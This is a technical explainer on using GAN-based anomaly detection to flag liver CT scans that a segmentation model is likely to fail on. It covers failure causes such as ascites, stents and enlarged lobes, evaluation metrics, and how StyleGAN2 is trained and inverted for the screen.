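# Using generative models to screen out scans that a medical segmentation model cannot handle

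## Why a segmentation model fails silently, and what an input screen does

Medical image segmentation means marking which parts of a scan belong to a given organ or lesion. Neural networks now do much of this work, labeling every point in a scan as inside or outside the liver, for example. A segmentation model learns from scans that people have outlined by hand, and it can go badly wrong on a scan containing something those examples lacked. An input screen is a second program that flags scans on which the segmentation model will probably fail. A screen can use a generative model, a network that learns the distribution of its training images so that it can produce new ones or estimate how probable a given image is.

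A liver model from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston shows why an input screen would be useful. In *Automated Contouring of Contrast and Noncontrast Computed Tomography Liver Images* (Anderson, Lin and colleagues, 2021), three radiation oncologists compared the model's outlines with hand-drawn ones for 50 patients, without knowing which was which. In 48 cases (96%), at least one oncologist judged the model's outline fit for immediate clinical use. By the stricter measure of majority vote, the figure was 81%, against 89% for the hand-drawn outlines. The other two patients had something in the abdomen that no training scan had contained. One had a biliary stent, a small tube that holds a bile duct open, and the model left out part of the liver on some slices. The other had ascites, free fluid in the abdomen, and the model labeled the fluid as liver. The model outputs only a mask, so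 it gave no warning of either error.

That result is old, but the problem persists. *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software* (2025) found a biliary stent or drain in four of the six liver scans on which one commercial product did worst. MD Anderson's own later model was trained on 2,840 CT scans, which included patients with stents and ablation needles, according to Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) found that this model still failed on 13 of 400 routine scans, most often by leaving out part of an enlarged left lobe.

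### CT scans and the uses of a liver outline

A CT scanner rotates an X-ray source around the body, and a computer turns the measurements into cross-sectional pictures called slices. The stacked slices form a three-dimensional grid of small boxes called voxels. In the scans Bennett and colleagues used to set their thresholds, the median voxel was 0.8 mm wide and the median slice was 3 mm thick. Each voxel holds one number, in Hounsfield units, for how strongly the material there absorbs X-rays. Water is 0, air is −1,000, soft organs fall in a narrow band slightly above water, and metal is in the thousands.

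A monitor cannot usefully show that whole range in shades of grey, so radiologists view a part of it, called the display window. Woodland, Altaie and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*, used a level (the centre of the window) of 50 and a width of 350, the default for viewing the liver in one radiotherapy planning program. Everything below −125 turns black, everything above 225 turns white, and the values between are spread over the grey levels from 0 to 255. A metal stent and dense bone both appear pure white. Liver and the fluid beside it remain distinguishable, but not by much. The liver in Anderson and colleagues' training scans averaged 80 with a standard deviation of 42, so plain water, at 0, is less than two standard deviations below average liver.

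Radiotherapy planners need the outline to aim radiation at a tumour and track the dose to the rest of the organ. Drawing it by hand can take 30 minutes, while Anderson and colleagues' model needed less than a tenth of a second per slice. Surgeons use the outline to measure volume, including how much liver will remain after part of it is removed. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence‐Based Liver‐Related Semantic Segmentation Techniques and Applications* (2026) describes this remaining volume as the primary predictor of liver failure after the operation. *CT-Based Liver Segmentation for Liver Surgery* (2026) adds that a living donor's liver must provide enough volume for both donor and recipient, and warns that even small errors in the outline can change the surgical plan.

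A third use is in thermal ablation, in which a physician destroys a tumour with heat from a needle and then checks that a wide enough margin of tissue around it has also died. Software can align the scans from before and after the procedure, but it must account for changes in the liver's shape, and the biomechanical models that do this need an outline of the whole organ.

### Grading an outline

The usual grade is the Dice score. If A is the set of voxels in the model's mask and B the set in a reference mask drawn by a person, then

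Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

which is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that share no voxel. For an organ as large as the liver the score forgives a great deal. Suppose that the true liver measures 1,500 ml and the model misses a 100 ml piece of it but is otherwise perfect. The Dice score is 2 × 1,400 / (1,400 + 1,500), or about 0.97. Anderson and colleagues' two unusable outlines scored 0.94 and 0.72, while the average on their ordinary test scans was 0.95 to 0.96. Nobody would have picked out the first of the two by its number.

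Surface Dice measures agreement at the boundary instead. It is the fraction of points on the two surfaces that lie within a set tolerance of the other surface (2 mm in Bennett and colleagues' work), so a bulge or a missing corner lowers the score more. It is still a proxy for a clinician's judgment. *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software* (2026) reports that reviewers rated the outline of a partly collapsed lung a failure despite good metrics, and accepted some bladder outlines despite poor ones. Bennett and colleagues had no reference masks for their routine scans, so they counted an outline as a failure if a reader would have to edit a tenth or more of the liver slices before using it.

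### Why no warning comes with a bad outline

Segmentation amounts to classification repeated for every voxel. The network computes two scores for each one, z₁ for liver and z₀ for background, and converts them into a probability of liver:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₀))

A cutoff then turns the probabilities into a mask. For the best of Anderson and colleagues' models, the mask included every voxel with a probability above 0.3. The network can only label each voxel as liver or not liver, and has no output for a scan it cannot handle. Given a scan of a head, it still computes two scores per voxel and returns any voxels above the cutoff. The mask could be empty, but this is not guaranteed. A clean-up step then kept only the largest connected piece, because a person has one liver. This removes smaller, detached pieces but not errors that touch the liver, and ascites misread as liver can easily touch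 it.

On unfamiliar tissue, p does not necessarily fall towards 0.5, because it depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 5 gives a probability of 0.993 whether the voxel holds liver or fluid. Training pushes the gap in the right direction for voxels in the training scans but does not constrain it for kinds of voxel missing from those scans, so on unfamiliar tissue the gap is whatever the learned weights happen to produce. Woodland and colleagues (2024) observe that in practice networks tend to be highly confident on such inputs too. Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection*, found on head CT that even a network designed to report its own uncertainty does not reliably avoid the problem. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, use the term silent failure for a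 wrong result with no sign that anything is amiss.

### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers call the inputs that cause such failures out-of-distribution (OOD), a term with two senses. Traditionally, an input is OOD if its content differs in kind from the training data. Strictly, this means that its correct label is one that training never covered, as when a classifier of cats and dogs is given a picture of a frog. In safety-critical work, an input is often called OOD if the model cannot generalise to it.

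The second sense is the useful one for a liver model. Hong and colleagues argue that the idea of a new label makes sense for lesions, which come in many kinds, but not for organs. The liver of a patient with a stent, for example, is still liver. A strict reading of the first sense would therefore accept both of the scans on which the 2021 model failed. A loose reading, in which any novelty counts, would reject a scan from a new machine even if the model would segment it well. Woodland and colleagues in 2024 adopted the second sense and sorted test scans by the model's Dice score. A scan counted as OOD if it scored below 0.95, or below 0.80 for one model that rarely reached 0.95.

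An in-distribution scan can also show disease. Graham and colleagues trained their head CT models on patients who all had bleeding in the brain, because the segmentation model was meant to outline bleeds. A screen for a model used on liver cancer patients should accept scans that show tumours.

A generative model has no information about how the segmentation model handles a scan. It measures novelty, the first sense of OOD, but people use it to predict failure, the second sense. Novelty and failure coincide for stents and ascites. Much of the case for generative screens depends on how often they coincide elsewhere, which only tests against real failures can show.

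Graham and colleagues also separate OOD scans by how far they are from the intended input. A far-OOD scan shows the wrong organ or comes from the wrong modality (the type of imaging, such as MRI in place of CT). A near-OOD scan is the intended kind but has an artefact or corruption, as with the stent and the ascites. Far-OOD scans usually reach a model through human error, and rejecting them is an easy decision because any liver outline in a head scan is wrong. The decision is harder for a near-OOD scan, because the model may still segment it well.

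### From scan to score to decision

A generative screen works in four steps.

1. Before deployment, engineers train a generative model on scans like those that the segmentation model learned from. They need no outlines for this, and no examples of bad scans.
2. When a new scan arrives, the generative model processes it. In the version that Woodland and colleagues built for abdominal CT in 2025, a program searches for the closest image that the model can produce, the reconstruction. In Graham and colleagues' version for head CT, the model estimates how probable the scan is.
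3. The program reduces the result to a single score s(x), larger for stranger scans. It may be the difference between scan and reconstruction, or the estimated probability with its sign reversed after taking the logarithm.
4. The program compares the score with a threshold τ. If s(x) ≤ τ, the scan goes on to the segmentation model. If s(x) > τ, it goes to a person.

The reconstruction version assumes that a model trained only on familiar abdomens cannot draw a needle or a pool of fluid. Its closest reconstruction should therefore leave the object out, so that the object shows up as a difference between the reconstruction and the original scan. In *StyleGAN2-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Imaging*, Woodland, Wood and colleagues (2023) found that their generator could not reproduce either, but the scores they computed from the differences separated such scans only modestly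 from ordinary ones.

Because the screen is separate from the segmentation model, a hospital can add one to a model already in use, or use one screen for several models with a different threshold for each. This requires training a second network. Hospitals can also choose what happens when a scan is flagged. Graham and colleagues propose withholding flagged scans from the segmentation model, whereas Woodland and colleagues in 2023 had in mind a detector that runs alongside the model and warns the clinician.

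Clinicians already check outlines before treating anyone, but a warning could still help because reviewers may rely too much on a machine's output, a tendency called automation bias. Woodland and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper that good models make this bias worse, because a reviewer who nearly always sees acceptable work has little reason to keep looking hard. At the failure rate in Bennett and colleagues' internal test, a reviewer would see about 30 good outlines for every bad one. The argument is plausible, but Woodland and colleagues did not measure the effect in that paper. Time pressure can also weaken the check. *The effects of measurement errors on minimum ablative margins after thermal ablation* (2026) notes that a radiologist can normally correct the software's outlines, but has little time to do so when checking margins during the procedure itself.

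A screen can also do harm. Woodland and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that frequent false alarms reduce attention and trust, and that a failure the screen misses may look safer than it would have without a screen.

### Measuring a screen

Both harms can be measured. Sensitivity is the share of failures that the screen flags, and specificity is the share of valid scans (those the model segments acceptably) that the screen lets through. The table applies these measures to one of the simplest detectors that Bennett and colleagues tried, which averages the segmentation model's own confidence over the scan and flags the scan if the average is low. The counts are calculated from the rates they report, and those in the lower row are accurate to within a scan or two.

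| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation failed | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Segmentation acceptable | 77 | 310 | 387 |

Sensitivity is 7/13, or 0.54, and specificity is 310/387, or 0.80. The model's confidence therefore carries some information about failure, but it does not flag nearly half the failures. Because failures are rare, a reviewer still receives 11 good outlines for every bad one, even with a specificity of 0.80.

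Both figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more failures but also causes more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen valid scan, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With 13 failures and 387 valid scans there are 5,031 such pairs, and this detector, with an AUROC of 0.64, scored the failure higher in about 3,200 of them. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 0.80, so 13 failures are too few to rule out chance performance.

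An AUROC also depends on what counts as a positive case. Bennett and colleagues compared failed segmentations with acceptable ones. Woodland and colleagues (2025) compared images with unusual content with ordinary images, whether or not a segmentation model had failed on them. A screen can reach an AUROC near 1 on the second comparison by distinguishing head scans from abdominal scans, and still miss the abdominal scans that the segmentation model gets wrong.

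## Which scans break a liver segmentation model

The scans that a segmentation model fails on depend on its training data. Woodland and colleagues noted in 2024 that the successor to the 2021 MD Anderson model, trained on 2,840 scans, had training scans with stents, ablation needles and surgical clips, which the earlier model lacked. In 2026, Bennett and colleagues described the successor's failures in routine care and named none of these objects as a cause. The most common failure was an outline that missed part of an enlarged left lobe. Other failures occurred in patients with multiple cysts or metastases (tumours that have spread from another organ), a distended stomach, or previous portal venous embolisation, which blocks part of the liver's blood supply.

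Which scans are difficult therefore depends on the model. But the same kinds of outlining errors recur across models, so older models still illustrate them even where their error rates are out of date.

### Fluid

Ascites shows on CT as an even grey area around the liver, somewhat darker than the organ. *A pipeline for automated deep learning liver segmentation (PADLLS)* gives a typical range of 5 to 15 Hounsfield units for simple fluid. The fluid lies directly against the liver, and the usual error is to include some of it in the liver outline. Two older networks, V-net and H-DenseUnet, did this. The pipeline deleted ascites from the mask with a cutoff of 15 Hounsfield units, which reduced the error on one example scan about twofold for V-net and fivefold for H-DenseUnet. The drawback is that the rule would also tend to remove cysts inside the liver, since their fluid can have a similar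 density.

Commercial software has the same weakness. *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software* describes a patient whose liver touched ascites on one side and the gallbladder below. All the software outlines included the whole gallbladder and some of the fluid.

### Metal and barium

Metal absorbs so much of the X-ray beam that dark and bright streaks spread from it across the slice. The streaks probably matter more than the metal's own brightness. The model Bennett and colleagues evaluated caps input values at 191 Hounsfield units, so a needle appears no brighter than dense bone. Streaks can have any value, including those of liver, and can hide the organ's edge.

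A stent or drain can also let gas into the bile ducts. In the commercial comparison, four of the worst results from one product, Limbus Contour, involved a stent or drain, and three of those four had gas in the ducts. There is no consensus guideline on whether to count this gas as liver. The hospital's reference outlines usually included it, but in one case the reference excluded it and the software included it. Some of these poor results therefore reflect the lack of an agreed definition more than a failure of the model.

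Patients sometimes swallow barium before a scan to make the stomach stand out, and it caused errors in two other products. Five of the 11 worst liver outlines from MIM Contour ProtégéAI included part of a barium-filled stomach. Radformation AutoContour included the heart, the stomach or both in 12 of its 13 worst outlines, nine on scans with barium and three on scans without. But the MIM software outlined the liver correctly on other scans with barium.

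### Anatomy changed by disease or treatment

The left lobe normally tapers off towards the left side of the body. If disease or treatment reduces the working tissue on the right, the left lobe can grow to compensate, sometimes as far as the ribs. The enlarged lobe still looks like liver, and only its extent is unusual. A network that has learned where livers usually end may stop its outline there, which would explain why Bennett and colleagues saw this error more than any other. The same error appears in the commercial comparison, where the outline of a liver that reached the left ribs stopped short of them.

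Physicians use portal venous embolisation to produce this kind of growth before an operation. They block the branch of the portal vein that feeds the part of the liver to be removed, so that the rest enlarges. Bennett and colleagues list embolisation as a separate cause, but the two causes probably overlap. The enlarged part is usually the part the patient will keep, so an outline that misses some of it makes the remaining liver look smaller than it is.

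Cysts and metastases are difficult for a different reason, because the outline should include them although they do not look like healthy liver. A few small lesions rarely matter, but once lesions replace much of the organ, the model may leave out large areas, as it did on a scan with extensive metastases in Bennett and colleagues' evaluation. Patel, Celaya and colleagues (2024), in *Training robust T1-weighted magnetic resonance imaging liver segmentation models*, saw the same failure on MRI in a patient with a large, uniform mass in the right lobe. All three of their networks left out part of the lobe, and one missed the entire liver on another image of the same patient, taken at a different time after contrast agent was injected. This makes screening harder, because a screen must pass most scans with tumours but flag those with so much tumour that the model fails.

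Neighbouring organs also cause errors. A distended stomach lies close to the left lobe, and its contents can have a density similar to the liver's. *Liver segmentation* (Gotra, Sivakumaran and colleagues, 2017) lists the borders with the stomach, heart, spleen and diaphragm as places where CT outlines often go wrong. That review covers an earlier generation of software, but the products tested in 2025 made errors at some of the same borders.

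### The wrong body region, and faults in the scan

On a scan of the head or pelvis, the correct liver mask is empty. The Dice score is then 2 × 0 / (|A| + 0), where |A| is the volume the model marks, so the score is zero whether the model marks one voxel or a litre of tissue. In 2025, Woodland and colleagues used slices of the brain, lungs, neck and pelvis to test whether their generative model could identify such scans as foreign.

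Bennett and colleagues filtered out this kind of input, so the failures they describe could not have included it. From 17,911 scans in liver CT studies, they kept those whose description mentioned the liver and removed any that were not in the usual cross-sectional plane, were unfit for diagnosis or showed only part of the liver. This left 1,890 scans. A hospital that feeds scans to a model automatically would have to do similar sorting or rely on a screen to do it.

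Acquisition faults are a less clear-cut cause of failure. Patel and colleagues found that motion and noise on MRI led their networks to miss parts of the liver. On CT, soft-tissue contrast was poor in two of the six scans that Limbus Contour outlined worst and one of the eight that Siemens syngo.via outlined worst. Processing can also go wrong after a good scan, for example if software stores or reads its orientation incorrectly.

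In *Comparative evaluation of uncertainty estimation and decomposition methods on liver segmentation*, Cangalovic, Thielke and Meine (2023) tested an extreme version of that last fault. They trained networks on 32 abdominal CT scans from a public collection and tested them on 33 others, both in their original orientation and rotated by 180 degrees. Each network ran 20 times per scan, with a random part switched off each time, which gave 20 slightly different estimates of the probability that each voxel was liver.

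From these they calculated two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when a boundary is so blurred that people would disagree about it, and more training does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Both use the entropy of a probability p,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. The aleatoric part is the average of the 20 entropies. The epistemic part is what remains of the total:

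epistemic = H(average of the 20 probabilities) − average of the 20 entropies

If all 20 runs give a voxel a probability of 0.5, the aleatoric part is 1 and the epistemic part is 0. If instead ten runs give 0.99 and ten give 0.01, each run is confident but the runs disagree, so the aleatoric part is 0.08 and the epistemic part is 0.92.

The segmentation failed on the rotated scans, and the networks confidently outlined the spleen. This may be because a half turn within the slice would put the spleen on the side where the liver normally is. Average epistemic uncertainty rose considerably, while average aleatoric uncertainty fell slightly. A detector that used only aleatoric uncertainty would therefore have rated the rotated scans slightly safer than the normal ones.

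Cangalovic and colleagues also tested the networks on one scan with more severe ascites than any in the public collection. The networks produced a usable outline and mistook only part of the fluid for liver, and the uncertainty was high in the mistaken areas. Severe ascites therefore does not always make an outline unusable, but one scan is too few to estimate how often it does.

### New scanners and hospitals

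Scans may also come from hospitals and machines that were not represented in a model's training data. Bennett and colleagues tested their model on 100 patients scanned at 69 outside sites in seven countries, on 31 types of scanner. The model failed on five of these patients, compared with 13 of 400 at MD Anderson. The average rating on a five-point scale was 4.49 at the outside sites and 4.47 at MD Anderson, a difference easily explained by chance. The change of hospital therefore had little visible effect on performance, although five failures in 100 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 2% to 11%.

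Segmentation models fail more easily on MRI than on CT, because MRI brightness values have no fixed scale like CT's Hounsfield scale. Patel and colleagues trained on five collections of scans at a time and tested on a sixth. For two of their three network designs, accuracy was generally lower than when they trained and tested within one collection.

A generative model trained on one hospital's scans could still give images from a new scanner high anomaly scores because their noise or sharpness is unfamiliar, even if the segmentation model handles them well.

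### Training on more scans instead

If failures come from gaps in the training data, filling those gaps is an obvious alternative to screening. In *Quality versus quantity of training datasets for artificial intelligence–based whole liver segmentation*, Castelo, O'Connor and colleagues (2026) examined how much this helps by training models of the same design on between 56 and 2,840 scans. The "curated" sets contained only outlines that a radiologist had drawn or checked. The "mixed" sets added outlines from trainees and early AI models, of which a radiologist reviewed only the 65 that differed most from a trained model's output.

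When the training set was small, performance depended on which scans it happened to include. Eight models, each trained on a different random sample of 56 scans, had average Dice scores from 0.955 to 0.964. The two worst models did especially poorly on their hardest quarter of test scans. Castelo and colleagues attribute this to training samples that happened to lack outliers, such as scans with metal artefacts.

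Larger sets helped, but the gains soon levelled off. In the table, a missed slice contains liver that the model's mask does not overlap at all. The 30 outside scans come from a public challenge and are included in the full test set of 249.

| Training scans | Average Dice, all 249 scans | Missed slices, all 249 scans | Missed slices, 30 outside scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56, mixed | 0.961 | 1.53% | 2.90% |
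| 710, mixed | 0.971 | 0.42% | 2.04% |
| 2,840, mixed | 0.971 | 0.45% | 2.24% |
| 244, curated | 0.971 | 0.63% | 2.64% |

A model trained on 244 carefully checked scans matched the average Dice of one trained on 2,840 mixed scans. This may be partly because the 244 scans came from the same two sources as 219 of the 249 test scans. When scored slice by slice, a model trained on 710 mixed scans did better than the curated one, both on the full test set and on the scans from other sources.

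The results support including rare objects in training. More than a fifth of the test scans contained ablation probes, and with an average Dice of 0.971, the model is unlikely to have failed on them routinely. But the results do not suggest that training data alone will remove the need for a screen. Quadrupling the mixed set from 710 to 2,840 scans did not reduce the missed slices, and the 2,840-scan model later left out parts of enlarged left lobes. Castelo and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using detectors, including generative ones, to help choose which scans are worth outlining for the next round of training.

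### Unusual scans and failing scans

The overlap between unusual scans and failing scans limits how well a novelty detector can screen out failures. Even a perfect detector, which flagged every unusual scan and no others, would have a sensitivity equal to the share of failures that look unusual and a specificity equal to the share of valid scans that look ordinary. If 5 of 13 failures and 40 of 387 valid scans looked unusual, its sensitivity would be 0.38 and its specificity 0.90.

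A scan's distance from the training data does not always match how well the model segments it. In their 2024 work on MRI, Woodland and colleagues measured this distance in the segmentation model's internal representation. One scan with a motion artefact lay unusually far out, although the model segmented it well. Six images of one patient, who had a large tumour and was missing parts of the liver, lay much farther out than the rest, but their Dice scores ranged widely. Twenty-six of the model's own training scans also lay far from the average, and a physician judged these to be low resolution.

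Failures on ordinary-looking scans are harder to explain. Five of the 11 worst outlines from the MIM software were broken into fragments, even where the edge of the liver was clear, and the reviewers found no convincing cause.

Retraining the segmentation model can widen the mismatch. The generative model that Woodland and colleagues built in 2025 treats needles as anomalies, but the training data for the 2,840-scan segmentation model included them. If the two were used together, the generative model would flag scans for needles that no longer cause the segmentation model much trouble. A hospital that updates its segmentation model therefore needs to check whether the screen still suits the new version.

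The table compares the two properties. The middle column is a judgment about appearance, and the last column draws on the CT and MRI results above.

| Input | Looks unusual? | Breaks the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Ascites | Yes | Sometimes; the outline spreads into the fluid |
| Stent, needle or clips | Yes, unless the screen's training scans included them | A stent broke the 2021 model; not a named cause of failure in 2026 |
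| Barium in the stomach | Yes | Often for two commercial products, but not on every scan |
| Enlarged left lobe | In extent only; the tissue looks normal | Yes; the most common failure in 2026 |
| Multiple cysts or metastases | Increasingly, as they replace more of the liver | Sometimes |
| Distended stomach | Slightly | Sometimes |
| Wrong body region | Yes | Yes, if the model outlines anything |
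| Scan rotated by 180 degrees | Yes | Yes, in the 2023 experiment |
| Motion or noise | Yes | Sometimes, on MRI |
| New hospital or scanner | Possibly | Little sign of it on CT in 2026; more often on MRI |
| Ordinary scan with clear edges | No | Occasionally, for no known reason |

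## Training the generative model and reconstructing a new scan

A generative screen treats anything missing from its training scans as unusual, so the choice of those scans largely determines what it flags. Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2021), a group at MD Anderson and Rice University, described one such screen for liver CT in a conference abstract, *GAN-Driven Anomaly Detection for Active Learning in Medical Imaging Segmentation*. They wanted to predict whether a segmentation model would fail on an image by checking whether the image could plausibly belong to that model's training data. An image passed if a generative model trained on such data could reconstruct it.

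### Choosing and preparing the scans

By this reasoning, the generative model should be trained on the same scans as the segmentation model. With a narrower set, the screen will flag scans that the segmentation model handles well. If the set is wider, the generative model may reconstruct features that were absent from the segmentation model's training scans, and the screen will let scans with those features through.

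The 2021 pilot used 96 scans, all taken without contrast agent. For the 2025 study, Woodland and colleagues combined 206 scans from Anderson and colleagues' work with 3,029 others, which the group had earlier used to test how well a generative model draws medical images. About 93% of the slices came from the larger set, so the generative model learned mostly from scans that the 2021 segmentation model was not trained on. If some of those scans showed stents or ascites, the generative model could learn to draw these features, even though the segmentation model would still fail on scans that contain them. The trained generative model drew ablated liver tissue, so it can certainly learn uncommon features from its training scans.

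The 3,029 scans are also older, dating from 2001 and 2002, while the test scans with needles date from 2020 to 2022. A newer scan may therefore be reconstructed poorly because of the scanner rather than the needle.

The group kept only slices that contained liver, applied the liver display window (level 50, width 350) to make the organ stand out, and saved each slice as a 512 × 512 greyscale image. Before using the model, a hospital would need some way to pick out the liver slices of a new scan, since even a slice through a healthy pelvis would be unlike the training images.

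They worked with single slices because a model of whole volumes at this resolution would not fit in GPU memory, and because a needle or pocket of fluid is small compared with a volume. The scans averaged about 48 liver slices each, so the reconstruction error from one needle could be lost among the small errors in the rest of the volume. The drawback is that the model has no information about neighbouring slices, so a structure that looks normal on each slice but runs through too many of them would pass the screening.

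In 2023, Woodland and colleagues held out 1,000 of their 153,945 slices for testing and described no grouping by patient. Slices a few millimetres apart are nearly identical, so a held-out slice may have had a close neighbour in the training set. The model would then reconstruct the held-out slice too well, making the gap between ordinary and anomalous images look wider than it is. In 2025, the group removed this problem by withholding all 254 scans of 50 randomly chosen patients, which left 136,908 slices for training.

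### The generator and the discriminator

The generative model is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator D receives either a real image x or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. In the standard formulation, the two networks pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

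min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E means the average over many images. If D gives real images a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, the sum is about −0.21. If G improves until D can no longer distinguish the two and gives every image 0.5, the sum falls to about −1.39. G never receives a real image and improves only through the gradients of D, which indicate how to change a generated image to make it look more real.

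The group chose StyleGAN2 because it produced some of the best high-resolution images available at the time. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, built it at the chip company NVIDIA, so the design is now old. It inherits from *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) a generator in two parts:

- The mapping network, eight layers deep, converts z into another vector, w.
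- The synthesis network draws the image. It starts from a learned 4 × 4 grid of values, the same for every image, and doubles the resolution seven times to reach 512 × 512.

The vector w enters the synthesis network at every layer. A learned formula converts it into a style vector, which holds one scale factor for each of the layer's feature maps (its intermediate images). Multiplying a feature map by a large factor makes its pattern more prominent in the picture. Each layer also receives a map of random noise, which supplies fine detail such as grain. The discriminator works roughly in reverse, reducing a full-resolution image to a single output. The discriminator and the synthesis network each have about 28 million adjustable weights.

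StyleGAN2's training includes an extra penalty that encourages a step of fixed length in w to change the image by a similar amount wherever the step begins. Karras and colleagues found that this made it much easier to find the w that produces a given image, which a screen must do to reconstruct a new scan.

### Training on limited data

A GAN of this size normally needs hundreds of thousands of images. With fewer, the discriminator memorises the training set and its gradients stop being useful to the generator. The group addressed this in two ways.

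The first was transfer learning, which meant starting from weights that StyleGAN2 had learned from 70,000 photographs of faces. A network that can already draw edges and textures has less left to learn, even though faces have little in common with abdomens.

The second was adaptive discriminator augmentation, which randomly distorts both real and generated images before the discriminator receives them. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*. They settled on flips, rotations, shifts and colour changes, applying each with probability p. The generator may learn to draw the distortions. If every image were rotated by a random multiple of 90 degrees, the discriminator could not distinguish upright images from sideways ones, and the generator could draw either without penalty. If some images skip the rotation,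 upright ones become the most common, and the generator can match that mixture only by drawing upright images. Karras and colleagues found that the generator was unlikely to reproduce the distortions while p stayed below 0.8.

The program adjusts p during training. It starts at zero, and after every four batches the program calculates

r = average of sign(D(x)) over real training images

where D(x) is now a raw score, positive for "real". The target is r = 0.6, which means that 80% of real images score positive. A higher value suggests memorisation, so p goes up. A lower value brings it down.

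Karras and colleagues found that every distortion was harmful when they trained on 140,000 images, about as many as the CT model had. But the CT slices came from only about 380 patients and many were near-duplicates, so memorisation was probably still a risk. If memorisation was not a risk, the adjustment would have kept p low.

The group also mirrored slices left to right. Mirroring, by contrast, enlarges the training set itself, so the generator learns to produce abdomens with the liver on either side. The screen would then not flag a scan just because software had stored it in mirror image. Whether the segmentation model could handle that scan depends on whether it was also trained on mirrored scans.

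Training ran until the networks had processed 25 million images, counting repeats. This took about four days on eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs, or two and a half days on eight of the newer H100s.

### Choosing a checkpoint

GANs do not improve steadily, so the program saved the weights after every 200,000 images, which gave about 125 versions. The group kept the one with the lowest Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. An image classifier called Inception, trained on everyday photographs, converts each image into a list of features. If μ₁ and Σ₁ are the mean and covariance of the features of the real images, and μ₂ and Σ₂ those of the generated ones, then

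FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. A generator that draws only one perfect abdomen therefore scores badly, because its images do not vary.

Inception was not trained on medical images, which casts doubt on its use for CT. Woodland, Wood and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Evaluating the Performance of StyleGAN2-ADA on Medical Images* by asking five people with a medical physics background to sort real slices from generated ones. They mistook generated images for real ones more often when the model had a lower FID, from 29% of the time for the worst model to 55% for the best. The correlation was strong (−0.91) but was based on only four models.

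The same experiments tested the two remedies on 10,600 slices. Training from scratch without augmentation gave an average FID of 10.70. Starting from a model trained on faces lowered it to 7.62, augmentation alone to 7.51, and both together to 5.22. Adding 143,345 slices without either remedy lowered it only to 8.45, so each remedy helped more than the extra data.

To put the 2025 model's FID in context, Woodland and colleagues compared the training slices with altered versions of the same slices. They also calculated the Fréchet SwAV Distance (FSD), a variant of the FID that takes its features from a different network.

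| Sets compared | FID | FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the training slices | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Generated slices and training slices | 3.37 | 0.96 |
| Two halves, one with added noise | 31.43 | 4.45 |
| Two halves, one blurred | 47.65 | 0.44 |

The generated slices were much closer to real ones than noisy or blurred real slices were when measured by FID, but the blurred slices were closer than the generated ones when measured by FSD. A radiologist found the anatomy in the generated slices convincing, but noticed some blurred borders between tissues and some loss of contrast.

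The FID was 31.1 in the 2021 pilot and 3.37 in 2025. The generated images almost certainly improved, since the 2022 experiments halved the FID without changing the data, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. Each measures the distance to a different set of real images, and the pilot's set contained only scans without contrast agent. FID also tends to be higher when calculated from fewer images, and the pilot's abstract does not include the number of images used.

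FID is also an imperfect measure for screening because it evaluates generated images as a group, whereas a screen has to reconstruct each valid scan. A generator could have a low FID and still be unable to reconstruct a normal but uncommon anatomy.

### Searching for the closest image

The trained generator turns w into an image, but a screen has to go the other way, from a new slice x to the w that best reproduces it. No formula does this, so a program searches for w by gradient descent, a procedure called latent inversion. It solves

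minimise over w and n: ‖φ(x) − φ(G(w, n))‖² + λR(n)

Here G is the synthesis network, n stands for its noise maps, and φ is VGG16, a network that was trained on photographs and converts an image into features. The first term is small when the two images look alike. The second, R(n), penalises visible structure in the noise maps and has a large weight, λ = 100,000.

Woodland and colleagues used the search program from StyleGAN2's official code with its default settings:

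1. The program passes 10,000 random vectors through the mapping network and averages the results. The search starts from this average w and from random noise maps.
2. At each step, it adds a small random vector to w so that the search explores more widely. The addition starts at 5% of the usual spread of w and shrinks to nothing by step 750.
3. The generator draws an image. The program shrinks both this image and the real slice to 256 × 256, passes them through VGG16 and computes the distance between their features.
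4. Backpropagation (the method that computes gradients in a neural network) shows how each number in w and n affects the result. The program changes them to reduce it and leaves the generator's weights alone. The changes grow over the first 50 steps and taper off over the last 250.
5. After 1,000 steps, the program draws the reconstruction from the final w. It uses the generator's original noise maps for this, so nothing that the search wrote into the noise can reach the picture.

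The search compares images at half resolution, using their features rather than individual pixels. A thin needle therefore affects the search less than it would at full size, and the resulting reconstruction may not have the smallest pixel error.

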